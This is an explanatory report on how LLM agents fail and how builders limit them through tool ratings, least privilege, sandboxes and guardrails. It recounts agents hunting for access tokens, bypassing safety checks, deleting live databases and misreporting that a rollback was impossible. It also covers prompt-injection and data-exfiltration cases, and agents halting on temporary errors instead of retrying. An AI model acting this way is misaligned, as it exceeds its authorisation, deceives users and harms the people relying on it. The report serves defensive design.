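# Supervising tool use, recovering from failed steps and placing guardrails in LLM agents

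## How an agent acts and how its actions go wrong

An LLM agent is a large language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a database or a payment service. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the user after each answer, an agent acts, reads the result and acts again, sometimes for dozens of steps before a person checks the outcome. Companies use agents to write software, look up information and serve customers. Developers want an agent to finish its work even when tools fail and to do no damage along the way, but these two goals are in tension.

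Unlike older automation, an agent chooses its own next step. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows, where a programmer fixes the path in code, from agents, where the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. Because nobody can list an agent's possible calls in advance, as a workflow's programmer can, the controls have to be placed around the model.

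The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. The model only writes text. The harness builds the prompt, runs the tools, keeps the history and enforces the builder's rules.

### The loop, with an $80 refund

One example is a support agent for an online shop, called the refund agent here. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe refunds as a natural job for agents, since the rules have exceptions and customers explain themselves in prose. The refund agent has six tools.

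| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `read_order` | Returns the items, price, payment and delivery status of an order |
| `read_policy` | Searches the shop's refund rules |
| `issue_refund` | Sends money back to the card that paid |
| `cancel_order` | Stops an order before it ships |
| `send_email` | Writes to the customer |
| `hand_to_staff` | Passes the case to a human colleague |

A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for the $80 back. The harness sends the model the shop's instructions, a description of the six tools and the customer's message. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In this case, it requests `read_order` with the order number 4417. The request has no effect until the harness runs it by querying the order database. The harness then adds the result to the history: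 one kettle, $80, delivered six days ago, no earlier refund.

The harness then calls the model again with the longer history. The model outputs a call to `read_policy`, and the result shows that the shop refunds damaged goods in full within 30 days. On the third pass, the model proposes `issue_refund` for order 4417 and $80. The harness passes that to the payment service, which returns a confirmation number. A fourth call emails the customer. On the fifth pass, the model writes a closing message without a tool call, so the harness stops.

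An agent's run ideally ends with a final answer, but OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also lists errors and a maximum number of turns among the common exit conditions. The turn limit is important because a model that has lost track of its task will often repeat itself. Nowaczyk (2025) warns in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that a tight loop of reasoning and acting can run out of control if no limits are set.

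Most tool errors do not end the loop, because the harness returns the error text to the model as a result and the model can try something else. But harnesses can mishandle a crash in the model service itself. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned a public collection of failed agent runs that included 58 by a system called Magentic-One. In 26 of those 58 runs, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent, and in 25 of the 26 the harness still printed a final answer that no agent had written. If this happened to the refund agent, the harness could send the customer a template message saying the money is on its way, even though the agent had crashed.

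### Faults that stop the work

Many failures are ordinary operational faults. A call to the payment service times out, the model sends the wrong arguments, or the agent's account lacks permission to issue refunds. Retrying helps with some of these faults but not others. In the test bench of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry succeeds half the time after a timeout but never after a permission refusal.

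*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a timeout that arrives after the server has begun or even completed the action. If an $80 payment to a customer has already gone through, an agent that treats the timeout as a failure and retries will pay the customer twice.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of earlier studies, lists calls with wrong argument values, names or types, and calls to functions that do not exist. It also reports that when a request leaves out a required parameter, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it. A customer who asks for a refund without giving an order number may therefore get a refund on somebody else's order.

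That last case is more dangerous than a fault that raises an error, which at least leaves a trace for the agent to read. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted faults in an agent's tools. Agents reported the fault 91% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error, but only 59% of the time when it returned a wrong value that looked right.

### Actions that do harm

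A harmful action may complete without an error, in which case error handling will not catch it. For example, an agent may send money to someone who should not receive it, even though the call has valid arguments, the agent's account has the required permission, and the payment service confirms the transfer.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's article about its coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take such an action. Most of the article's examples come from an internal incident log.

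**Overeager behaviour** occurs when an agent is trying to help but takes a step beyond what the user authorised. In one logged case, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. The refund agent might get around a $50 limit on `issue_refund` by splitting an $80 refund into two of $40.

An agent makes an **honest mistake** when it misjudges the blast radius, which is the most damage its action could do. For example, it may take a shared resource for a private one. In July 2026, a Claude Opus 5 agent mistook a production database for a test copy and destroyed it, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (the quoted words mean "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Backups saved only part of the data.

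In a **prompt injection** attack, somebody plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, to divert it from the user's task. For example, an attacker could add a line to a delivery note telling the refund agent to ignore its instructions and send $1,000. A support agent takes requests from strangers, so the attack can also come in the customer's own message. OpenAI's guide gives an example of this with nearly the same sentence.

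A **misaligned model** pursues a goal of its own. For example, a refund agent that had learned in training to value high customer ratings for their own sake might pay people who have no claim and word its case notes to hide it. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see such misalignment in practice, though it checked every model for it before release. This was Anthropic's judgement of its own models at the time.

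Overeager behaviour has the most evidence behind it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents took steps the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs, with rates from 15.4% to 23.7% depending on the model. More reasoning made little difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents were also no more restrained when the step would directly harm safety or privacy. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised step, and a builder who measures only task completion will count those runs as successes.

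*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates, from 43% to 61% for the most capable models. Each of its 648 tasks pairs a permitted route with a tempting shortcut that the user has not authorised, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary work. Two other results matter more to someone building an agent. More capable models exceeded their authorisation more often, so waiting for a better model may not help. And on 86% of the tasks, at least one run finished without doing so, which shows that most of the tasks could be completed by permitted means.

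The danger from injection depends heavily on the model. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison deserves some caution because Anthropic paid for the test, which left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions. Still, a builder cannot assume the low rate applies without knowing which model the agent uses.

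Operational faults and harmful actions are separate problems, but faults often lead to harmful actions. The search for tokens began with a failed login. In another logged case, a deployment command failed a safety check and the agent retried with a flag that skipped the check. Anthropic also describes an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. All three agents kept going after something broke, which is what builders want them to do.

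### Why long tasks need recovery

Builders want that persistence because the chance that every step succeeds falls as a task gets longer. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the task fails if any step does. Then a task of *N* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᴺ. At 95% per step, the four tool calls of the kettle refund all succeed 81% of the time, but twenty steps all succeed only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

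If the agent and its harness catch and repair four out of five failures, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%. The chance that all twenty steps succeed then rises to 82% (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), without any improvement to the model.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a task can have before its chance of success drops to a given level *s*. The limit is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the chance that each step succeeds. If *s* is one half, the limit is about 13.5 steps when *p* is 95% and about 69 when *p* is 99%. Repairing four in five failed steps raises *p* from 95% to 99%, so an agent can take on tasks about five times as long with the same chance of success.

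The four-in-five figure is only illustrative. The calculation's bigger weakness is that it treats errors as independent, when real errors affect one another. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, named one or more of the words each turn, and asked for a running total. They then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns at controlled rates. The more errors the record held, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason before answering largely avoided the effect, which is encouraging for current agents, though keeping a running total is very different from handling a complaint.

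Less controlled evidence supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues report that edits by SWE-agent, an early coding agent, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks could also produce this pattern, since they cause both the first failure and the next.

Dependence between steps can also make the formula underestimate success. If 95 runs in 100 go perfectly and the other five fail at every step, per-step success averages 95% and 95% of twenty-step tasks succeed, whereas the formula predicts 36%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a similar pattern in a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. According to the survey, independent compounding is a useful null model, but real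 outcomes are likely to be either fine or badly derailed. A builder can learn little about the derailed runs, which do the most damage, from an average per-step success rate.

Wang and colleagues sketch a model in which an agent's run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing outright. If contaminated runs never recover, about one in ten runs has not failed after 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten have not. The parameters are invented, but the example shows how much a run's survival depends on the recovery rate when errors linger.

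Their data suggest that agents are poor at noticing and correcting their own errors. In 95 failed runs, mostly question-answering tasks, the original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. In 68 of these runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but never fully removed the wrong belief or plan that caused the trouble. The sample excludes runs that recovered, so it cannot provide a repair rate. A language model also annotated the runs, with no human check on agreement. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the 82% figure, which counts a failure as repaired only if the agent notices it and corrects the cause.

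### Where the published advice comes from

The loop of acting and reading the result dates to 2022 in roughly its present form. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to alternate written thoughts with actions and to read an observation after each action. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, their method beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points. Its characteristic failure was that the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not break out of the repetition. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the explanation for the gains, attributing them to the close similarity between the prompt's worked examples and the test problems rather than to the mixing of thought and action. The loop is still in use, and ReAct now matters mostly as one way of planning.

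Anthropic's guide followed in December 2024, when people still disagreed about what "agent" meant. Anthropic described agents as models using tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their environment. Willison called this "a definition I can live with" in a blog post also titled *Building effective agents*. Anthropic advised builders to start with the simplest design that works, warned of "compounding errors", and recommended testing in isolated environments and capping the number of iterations.

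OpenAI's 2025 guide covered controls in more detail. In it, OpenAI advised builders to rate each tool by risk, layer several automatic checks, and involve a person when an agent keeps failing or is about to do something irreversible, such as cancelling an order or issuing a large refund. Both companies drew on experience with customers, and the models they wrote about are now several generations old. Neither guide included measurements of how well the recommended controls work.

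## Rating tools by risk and limiting what the agent can reach

A builder's first safety decision is what the agent can reach. The long-standing security rule of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires, but organisations often ignore it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. Extra permissions do little harm in a program that follows a fixed path, but an agent may use any permission it has.

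### Rating the refund agent's tools

The builder lists and rates every tool, then removes or narrows whatever the task does not need. OpenAI suggests rating a tool low, medium or high according to whether it reads or writes, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it requires and how much money is at stake. The harness can then use the rating to run a call at once, send it through an automatic check or hold it for a person. For the refund agent, the result might look like this.

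| Tool | Access | Permission needed | Money at stake | Reversible? | Rating and limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | Read | Order records | None | Nothing to reverse | Low: runs freely, for this customer's orders only |
| `read_policy` | Read | None | None | Nothing to reverse | Low: runs freely |
| `issue_refund` | Write | Payment service | Up to the order value | Rarely, once the money has left | High: under $50 runs automatically, $50 to $500 needs a person, more than $500 is impossible through the tool |
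| `cancel_order` | Write | Order system | One lost sale | Only by placing the order again | High: needs a person, unshipped orders only |
| `send_email` | Write | Shop's mail account | None directly | No | Medium: runs automatically, to the address on the order only |
| `hand_to_staff` | Write | Staff queue | None | Yes | Low: runs freely |

The dollar thresholds are examples, and a shop would set its own from its refund history. Under these limits, the $80 kettle refund waits for a member of staff.

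Several of the limits apply to a tool's arguments, because restricting the list of tools is not enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines least privilege at five levels: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the call, the call's arguments, the data returned, and the authority an agent passes to a sub-agent. For example, `read_order` can leave out card details, which the refund agent never needs. If the refund agent has a second agent search the refund rules, the second agent does not need `issue_refund`.

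The tool should apply the refund thresholds to the total refunded on an order, including earlier refunds, or the agent could get around them by splitting a refund. A fraudster with many orders could still collect many refunds of $49, so the shop also needs a daily ceiling. If the harness caps automatic refunds at $2,000 a day across all customers, the shop can lose no more than that to them each day, whatever the model does. The builder can calculate this part of the agent's blast radius before launch.

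Rating tools one at a time misses dangerous combinations. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, observe that sending an email is safe when its text depends only on a public document, but unsafe when the text depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. Their system, FORGE, records which earlier events may have influenced each proposed call, so it can block an outgoing message whose history contains both untrusted input and a secret. A simpler restriction is enough for the refund agent. It can read only the current customer's orders and email only the address on the order, so a hijacked agent has no other customer's details to leak.

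### Agents use more power than they need

A builder might keep a powerful tool available for difficult cases and trust the model to choose a less powerful one otherwise. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it, but three had more authority than necessary. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools used the normal personnel workflow, while the powerful ones wrote directly to the employee database or used master credentials.

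The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks when there were ordinary tools they hadn't tried. GPT-5.2 was among the more restrained, but it turned to powerful tools more often after ordinary ones failed. It chose a powerful tool first in five tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35.

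General safety training taught the small model Qwen2.5-7B to refuse more harmful requests, but not to avoid needlessly powerful choices. Its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 22% to 86%, while its rate of needlessly powerful choices also rose, from 50% to 61%.

Telling the model how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models, adding a privilege label and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the agent had tried all three ordinary ones, although repeating any ordinary call would have worked. Labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege did better. Qwen3.5-397B then completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool,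 up from 18.8%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never escalated too early, but it usually stopped and reported the temporary errors instead of retrying, so it completed only 20% of tasks with the default prompt.

These rates come from tasks that always offer a tempting alternative, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Labels take so little work that they are worth adding anyway. But if a shop has given the refund agent a general database tool just in case, removing it is safer than labelling it, because the agent could still misuse a labelled tool.

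### A limit in the prompt and a limit in software

If a builder writes "never refund more than $500" in the agent's instructions, the model will usually follow the rule. But the model's input also includes the customer's message and everything else the agent has read. The model may misread the rule, or follow an attacker's text instead.

The harness can enforce a $500 limit in code by checking the amount in each proposed call and not contacting the payment service if the amount is higher. A limit can also be set in the agent's credentials, so that the payment service refuses any request the agent's key does not cover. The credential limit still holds if the harness has a bug or the agent finds a way around it.

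Putting rules in the prompt reduces violations. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which used test episodes built to provoke forbidden calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made such calls in over 98% of episodes when it had not seen the policy and in 13% to 15% when it had. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a smaller drop in violations, from 95.3% to 40.7%, with individual models ranging from 25% to 85%. Its rules depended on facts about people and records that the model could not see and that no prompt wording can supply.

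Adding checks outside the model can prevent far more failures than prompting alone. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) compared prompted agents with and without an enforced boundary around their tools, using mock versions of two workplace systems. The boundary cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. Failures included protected data reaching the agent and forbidden actions being completed. The evaluation did not cover controls on writing to live systems, so it is weak evidence about actions such as issuing refunds.

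Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used simulated tools to test how an agent handled a customer demanding an immediate refund of $1,200, a request it should have passed to staff. The researchers work for Skilder, which sells the access-control system they evaluated. When the agent had every tool and only general instructions, it issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With Skilder's enforced cap of $500 per call, no refund exceeded $500, but in nine trials the agent issued a partial refund that nobody had requested.

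Specialist agents with support instructions in their prompts but no enforced cap handled 54 of 60 trials correctly, compared with 48 for the capped Skilder agent. Their six wrong refunds were also for $500. The refund agent needs both a good prompt, which made the right decision more likely in this test, and a cap, which limited the cost of a wrong one.

Software can enforce the order of steps as well as the amount. In another of the Skilder tests, policy allowed a refund only after the customer had declined two other remedies. Agents that had read the policy still paid too early in nine of 30 trials. A guard that checked for the earlier steps reduced this to zero, and successful runs rose from 20 to 27 because most blocked agents then completed the missing steps.

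Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a commercial version of this kind of enforcement in March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool request against rules kept outside the agent's code. The gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.

Enforced rules can still contain mistakes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule for refunds of "$500 or less", but the code only allows amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless, but the opposite mistake would pay a refund that should be refused, so a builder should test each limit at its boundary.

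### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated written instructions to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he was able to recover the data.

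The agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. A model's account of its own motives is poor evidence, and the configuration explains more. SaaStr wrote that the test and live versions of the app shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised, so the agent had direct access to the live database during development. The team had given eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze existed only as text in the agent's input.

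Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now edit the development database but can access only a read-only copy of the live one. Changes to table structure still reach the live database when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags those that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If these permissions had been in place in July 2025, the agent could not have run its deletion on the live database.

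Using a separate test database protects live data only if the agent cannot find credentials for the live one. In April 2026, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that the agent used a broadly scoped access token to delete the company's live database and backups. According to a news report reproduced there, the agent had hit a credential mismatch and then found the token in a file unrelated to its task. The disruption lasted 30 hours. A table of the agent's official tools would not have listed that token, so a builder also has to check which files and credentials those tools can reach.

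### Containing an agent that runs code

A shell is especially hard to rate because it can do anything its user account can do. A rule that inspects the command may miss what a script does once it starts. *ActPlane* (2026) places the rules in the operating system. It detected 77.2% of policy violations in a set of recorded agent runs, compared with between 34% and 40% for three common checks on tool calls.

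A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach, and the operating system applies the same limits to any program the agent starts.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* places sandboxes within a wider division of defences:

- The **environment** is where the agent runs. Sandboxes, file permissions and network limits determine what the agent can reach.
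- The **model** decides what to attempt. Training, system prompts and classifiers make harmful attempts less likely. In one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.
- **External content** includes web pages, files and data from connected services. A connector can pass a security audit and still load a document with hidden instructions, so the harness should inspect what tools return.

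Anthropic recommends starting with the environment. This makes sense because a file boundary works the same way whether the danger comes from a careless user, a mistaken model or an attacker.

Anthropic uses a different form of isolation for each of its three main agent products.

| Design | How it works | Cost | Remaining blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | Code runs on Anthropic's servers with files that last for one session | Container start-up, no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files | The container on Anthropic's servers |
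| Sandbox with a person (Claude Code) | Code runs on the user's computer, writes only inside the workspace and has no network access by default; the user decides on exceptions | Little delay, but the user must understand shell commands | The local workspace, plus whatever the user's exceptions expose |
| Sealed virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | Code runs in a simulated computer that sees only the folders the user shares | Starting a full virtual machine | The shared folders, plus any connected services |

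The choice depends partly on who supervises the agent. A software developer can usually judge whether a shell command is safe, but an office worker often cannot, so Anthropic gave Cowork a boundary that does not depend on the user's judgement. The temporary container is the closest match for the refund agent, since the agent runs on the shop's servers and serves strangers. The agent has no shell, and its builder should not add one unless a task requires it.

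A sandbox needs limits on both files and network access, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secret file it can read. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, a separate program holds the user's GitHub key. It attaches the key only after checking that the agent is sending its changes to the permitted branch. The refund agent's harness can hold the payment key in the same way, so the key never appears in the model's input.

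Sandboxing also cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed approval. This figure doesn't directly measure harm, but reducing prompts matters for safety because people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up.

### How data got past the boundaries

Anthropic disclosed several failures in these designs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user agreed to trust a project folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at start-up, and those settings could contain an attacker's commands. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before processing such files.

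In February 2026, a researcher on an internal security exercise tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs. The model's defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the theft.

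Another leak went through an address that Anthropic had approved. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service because the product depends on it. A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The filter checked only the destination, so it let the upload through.

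Anthropic now treats each entry on its list of approved addresses as permission to use every function available at that address, whereas it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It fixed the leak by adding a check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own key.

The same problem could affect the refund agent. If the harness allows all traffic to the payment service, the agent may also be able to reach functions that create payouts or change bank details. The shop should give the agent a key that works only for refunds, and the harness should reject requests that carry any other key.

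In Anthropic's experience, the well-tested isolation software held, but the filter the company wrote itself failed. A builder should therefore prefer established components and focus security testing on the code that connects them.

### What the limits cost

Isolation also hides an agent's activity from a company's security team. Companies often run software that monitors employees' computers for signs of attack, but that software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. A company that must monitor all its machines may therefore be unable to use the most isolated design.

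Setup and maintenance also take work, because somebody has to decide which roles need which tools, write the rules and update them when a tool changes. Anthropic first ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, but any failure at start-up made the product unusable. The company then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so the agent could still respond and help diagnose the failure.

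Limits can also keep agents from completing legitimate tasks. A ban on all external email would stop some data leaks, as Palumbo and colleagues note, but it would also stop the refund agent from answering customers. In Stettler and colleagues' tests, some weaker models struggled with the extra steps needed to unlock their tools, and some agents never recovered after a correct refusal. Replit's users now have to correct live data by hand because the agent cannot do it.

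*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging access controls by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop. A shop can start by counting the calls that its harness refused but staff later carried out by hand. If most of them are refunds of $50 to $60 on damaged goods, the shop can raise the limit on automatic refunds for damaged goods and leave its other limits alone.

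## Where to place checks in the agent's loop

The refund agent's limits would still let it pay $45 to a customer who has no claim. A builder needs guardrails to catch wrong actions that the agent has permission to take. Guardrails are automatic checks on what enters the agent, what it tries to do or what it returns. A guardrail can pass the material, block it or send back a correction. The harness can run guardrails at five points in the loop, and the position determines what information a check has and what harm it can still prevent.

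| Position | What the check inspects | What it can still prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's message | The whole run | Instructions hidden in later tool results, and the agent's own mistakes |
| Tool result | The text a tool returns, before the model reads it | A hidden instruction reaching the model | Attacks in the customer's message, and any effect of the call that has just run |
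| Proposed tool call | The tool's name and arguments, plus any history the harness supplies | The refund, cancellation or email | False facts behind a valid call, and calls the agent leaves out |
| Hand-off between agents | The request and data that one agent passes to another | False claims reaching the second agent | Whatever the second agent does next |
| Final answer | The closing message | A false promise or private detail reaching the customer | Refunds and emails that have already gone out |

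### Following a refund through the five positions

A check on the customer's message can stop a run before it starts. OpenAI suggests combining a classifier for injection attempts, another for off-topic requests, and simple rules such as length limits and blocklists. These would probably stop a message telling the refund agent to ignore its instructions and send $1,000. But they would not stop a polite but false claim about a cracked kettle, because the message contains nothing suspicious and the harness has not yet fetched the order that might contradict it.

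An instruction hidden in a delivery note arrives later, when `read_order` returns, so the harness has to inspect the result before adding it to the history. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* includes sample code that replaces a flagged result with a block message, so the model never reads the original text. Replacing the whole order record would delay an honest customer's refund, so removing only the delivery note might be better for the shop. Anthropic's auto mode also scans tool results at this point. A different defence is to fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text.

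The proposed tool call is the last point where a check can stop a refund. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. Before `issue_refund` runs, the harness can compare the amount with the order's price, the delivery date with the 30-day window, and the order's owner with the customer. These checks won't catch errors in the order record.

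The check also has to cover the arguments that matter. AWS's sample code sends only text arguments to the guardrail. For `issue_refund`, the guardrail would inspect an order number stored as text but skip an amount stored as a number. The sample is meant to find personal data and banned content, which mostly appear in text, but a shop that copied it would not be checking the size of refunds.

Hand-offs matter if the shop splits the work between a triage agent, which reads messages, and the refund agent, which has access to the payment tool. For example, a customer might write that a manager has already approved the refund, and the triage agent might summarize this as "refund approved by manager". The refund agent then receives the customer's claim as a statement from another agent. A check on the hand-off can look for the approval in the shop's records, or pass on only an order number and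 the customer's own words.

A check on the final answer can compare the agent's promises with the log. If the message tells the customer that $80 is on its way but the log has no confirmation number, the harness can hold the message back, but it has to do so before the customer starts reading. OpenAI's *Examples* for its guardrail library include a fast version that displays text while the checks run and a slow one that finishes the checks before displaying any text. The refund agent sends its email through `send_email` before the final answer exists, so neither version covers the email, and it needs its own check.

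### Rules or a model

A coded rule compares exact values, takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same input. It suits checks on amounts, dates, account owners and counts of earlier refunds. Rules work less well on language. One privacy rule in *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rejects any message containing terms such as "password" or "credit card", even when they appear only in a refusal. On `send_email`, that rule would block a warning that the shop never asks for passwords.

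Rules also miss cases their writers did not foresee. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an evaluation in which a layer of rules missed 52.9% of the cases it should have caught. Three language models judging the same collection were between 83.6% and 85.2% accurate. Accuracy also counts harmless cases, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a miss rate above half is high for a check working alone.

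A model can judge whether a customer's description amounts to damage, or whether an email promises something the policy does not offer, but it is slower than code and can be fooled. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a single token (a word or part of one) is enough to mislead some judging models. AWS recommends combining code and model checks, partly to keep delays short. For the refund agent, code should decide everything the order record can settle, and a model should handle only the questions that depend on meaning.

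### Blocking or running in parallel

A blocking check finishes before the agent continues. A parallel check runs while the agent works and interrupts the agent if it finds a problem. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, the Agents SDK, states that input guardrails run in parallel by default. It warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a guardrail triggers.

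Suppose a customer tells the refund agent to skip its usual steps and refund $45 at once. The amount is under $50, so no person has to approve it. With invented but plausible timings, a parallel check might go like this:

- **0.0 seconds:** The harness starts the input check and the agent together.
- **0.4 seconds:** The model proposes `issue_refund` for $45.
- **0.6 seconds:** The payment service confirms the refund.
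- **0.8 seconds:** The input check flags the message, and the harness stops the run.

The guardrail flagged the refund in the log, but only after the money had gone. A blocking check would have prevented the refund, but it would also have made every customer wait another 0.8 seconds.

Model-based checks can take much longer than this. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on the model Qwen3-32B took an average of 1.88 seconds to plan a step without a guardrail and 6.98 seconds with one, including the time to revise rejected plans. If a check that slow ran in parallel, the agent could often complete an action before the check finished.

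OpenAI recommends a blocking check when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and a parallel one when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. The refund agent can get most of the benefits of both if the harness starts the input check immediately, lets the agent read the order and the policy in the meantime, and holds `issue_refund`, `cancel_order` and `send_email` until the check passes. Reading takes at least two model calls, so an honest customer would seldom notice the wait.

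### Stopping the run or returning a correction

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a guardrail on a tool can allow the call, reject it with a message to the model, or raise an error that halts the run. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes a separate library that, by default, rejects the call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. If the refund agent proposes a refund 40 days after delivery, the harness can reject the call with a message that the order is outside the 30-day window and the agent should hand the case to staff.

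Shi and colleagues tested how much it helps to replace a forbidden action instead of only blocking it. Their Organizational Control Layer checks each proposed action against fixed rules and can replace a rejected action with a permitted one. A seller agent running on Qwen-plus negotiated with 50 simulated difficult buyers, some of whom demanded very low prices or private data. Without controls, 6% of negotiations ended in a deal with no rule broken. Blocking forbidden actions raised this to 60%. Blocking and replacing them, for example by increasing an offer to the seller's minimum price, raised it to 94% and cut the average negotiation from 8.5 rounds to 3.1. Both versions stopped every forbidden action.

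In a similar test with GPT-5.4-mini, 94% of negotiations ended in agreement without control and 96% with it. The seller's average reward fell from 26.95 to 18.39 with control, though the higher figure includes profit from deals that broke the rules.

The team then compared its Organizational Control Layer with ToolGuard, which turns a company's written policies into checking code. Both used Qwen-plus, the same 50 buyers and the same rules, and the ToolGuard setup let the model revise each rejected proposal once. Neither system let through a violation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the evaluator tested only the rules that both systems were enforcing. The Organizational Control Layer reached valid deals in 88% of negotiations and ToolGuard in 92%, a difference of two negotiations that could easily be chance.

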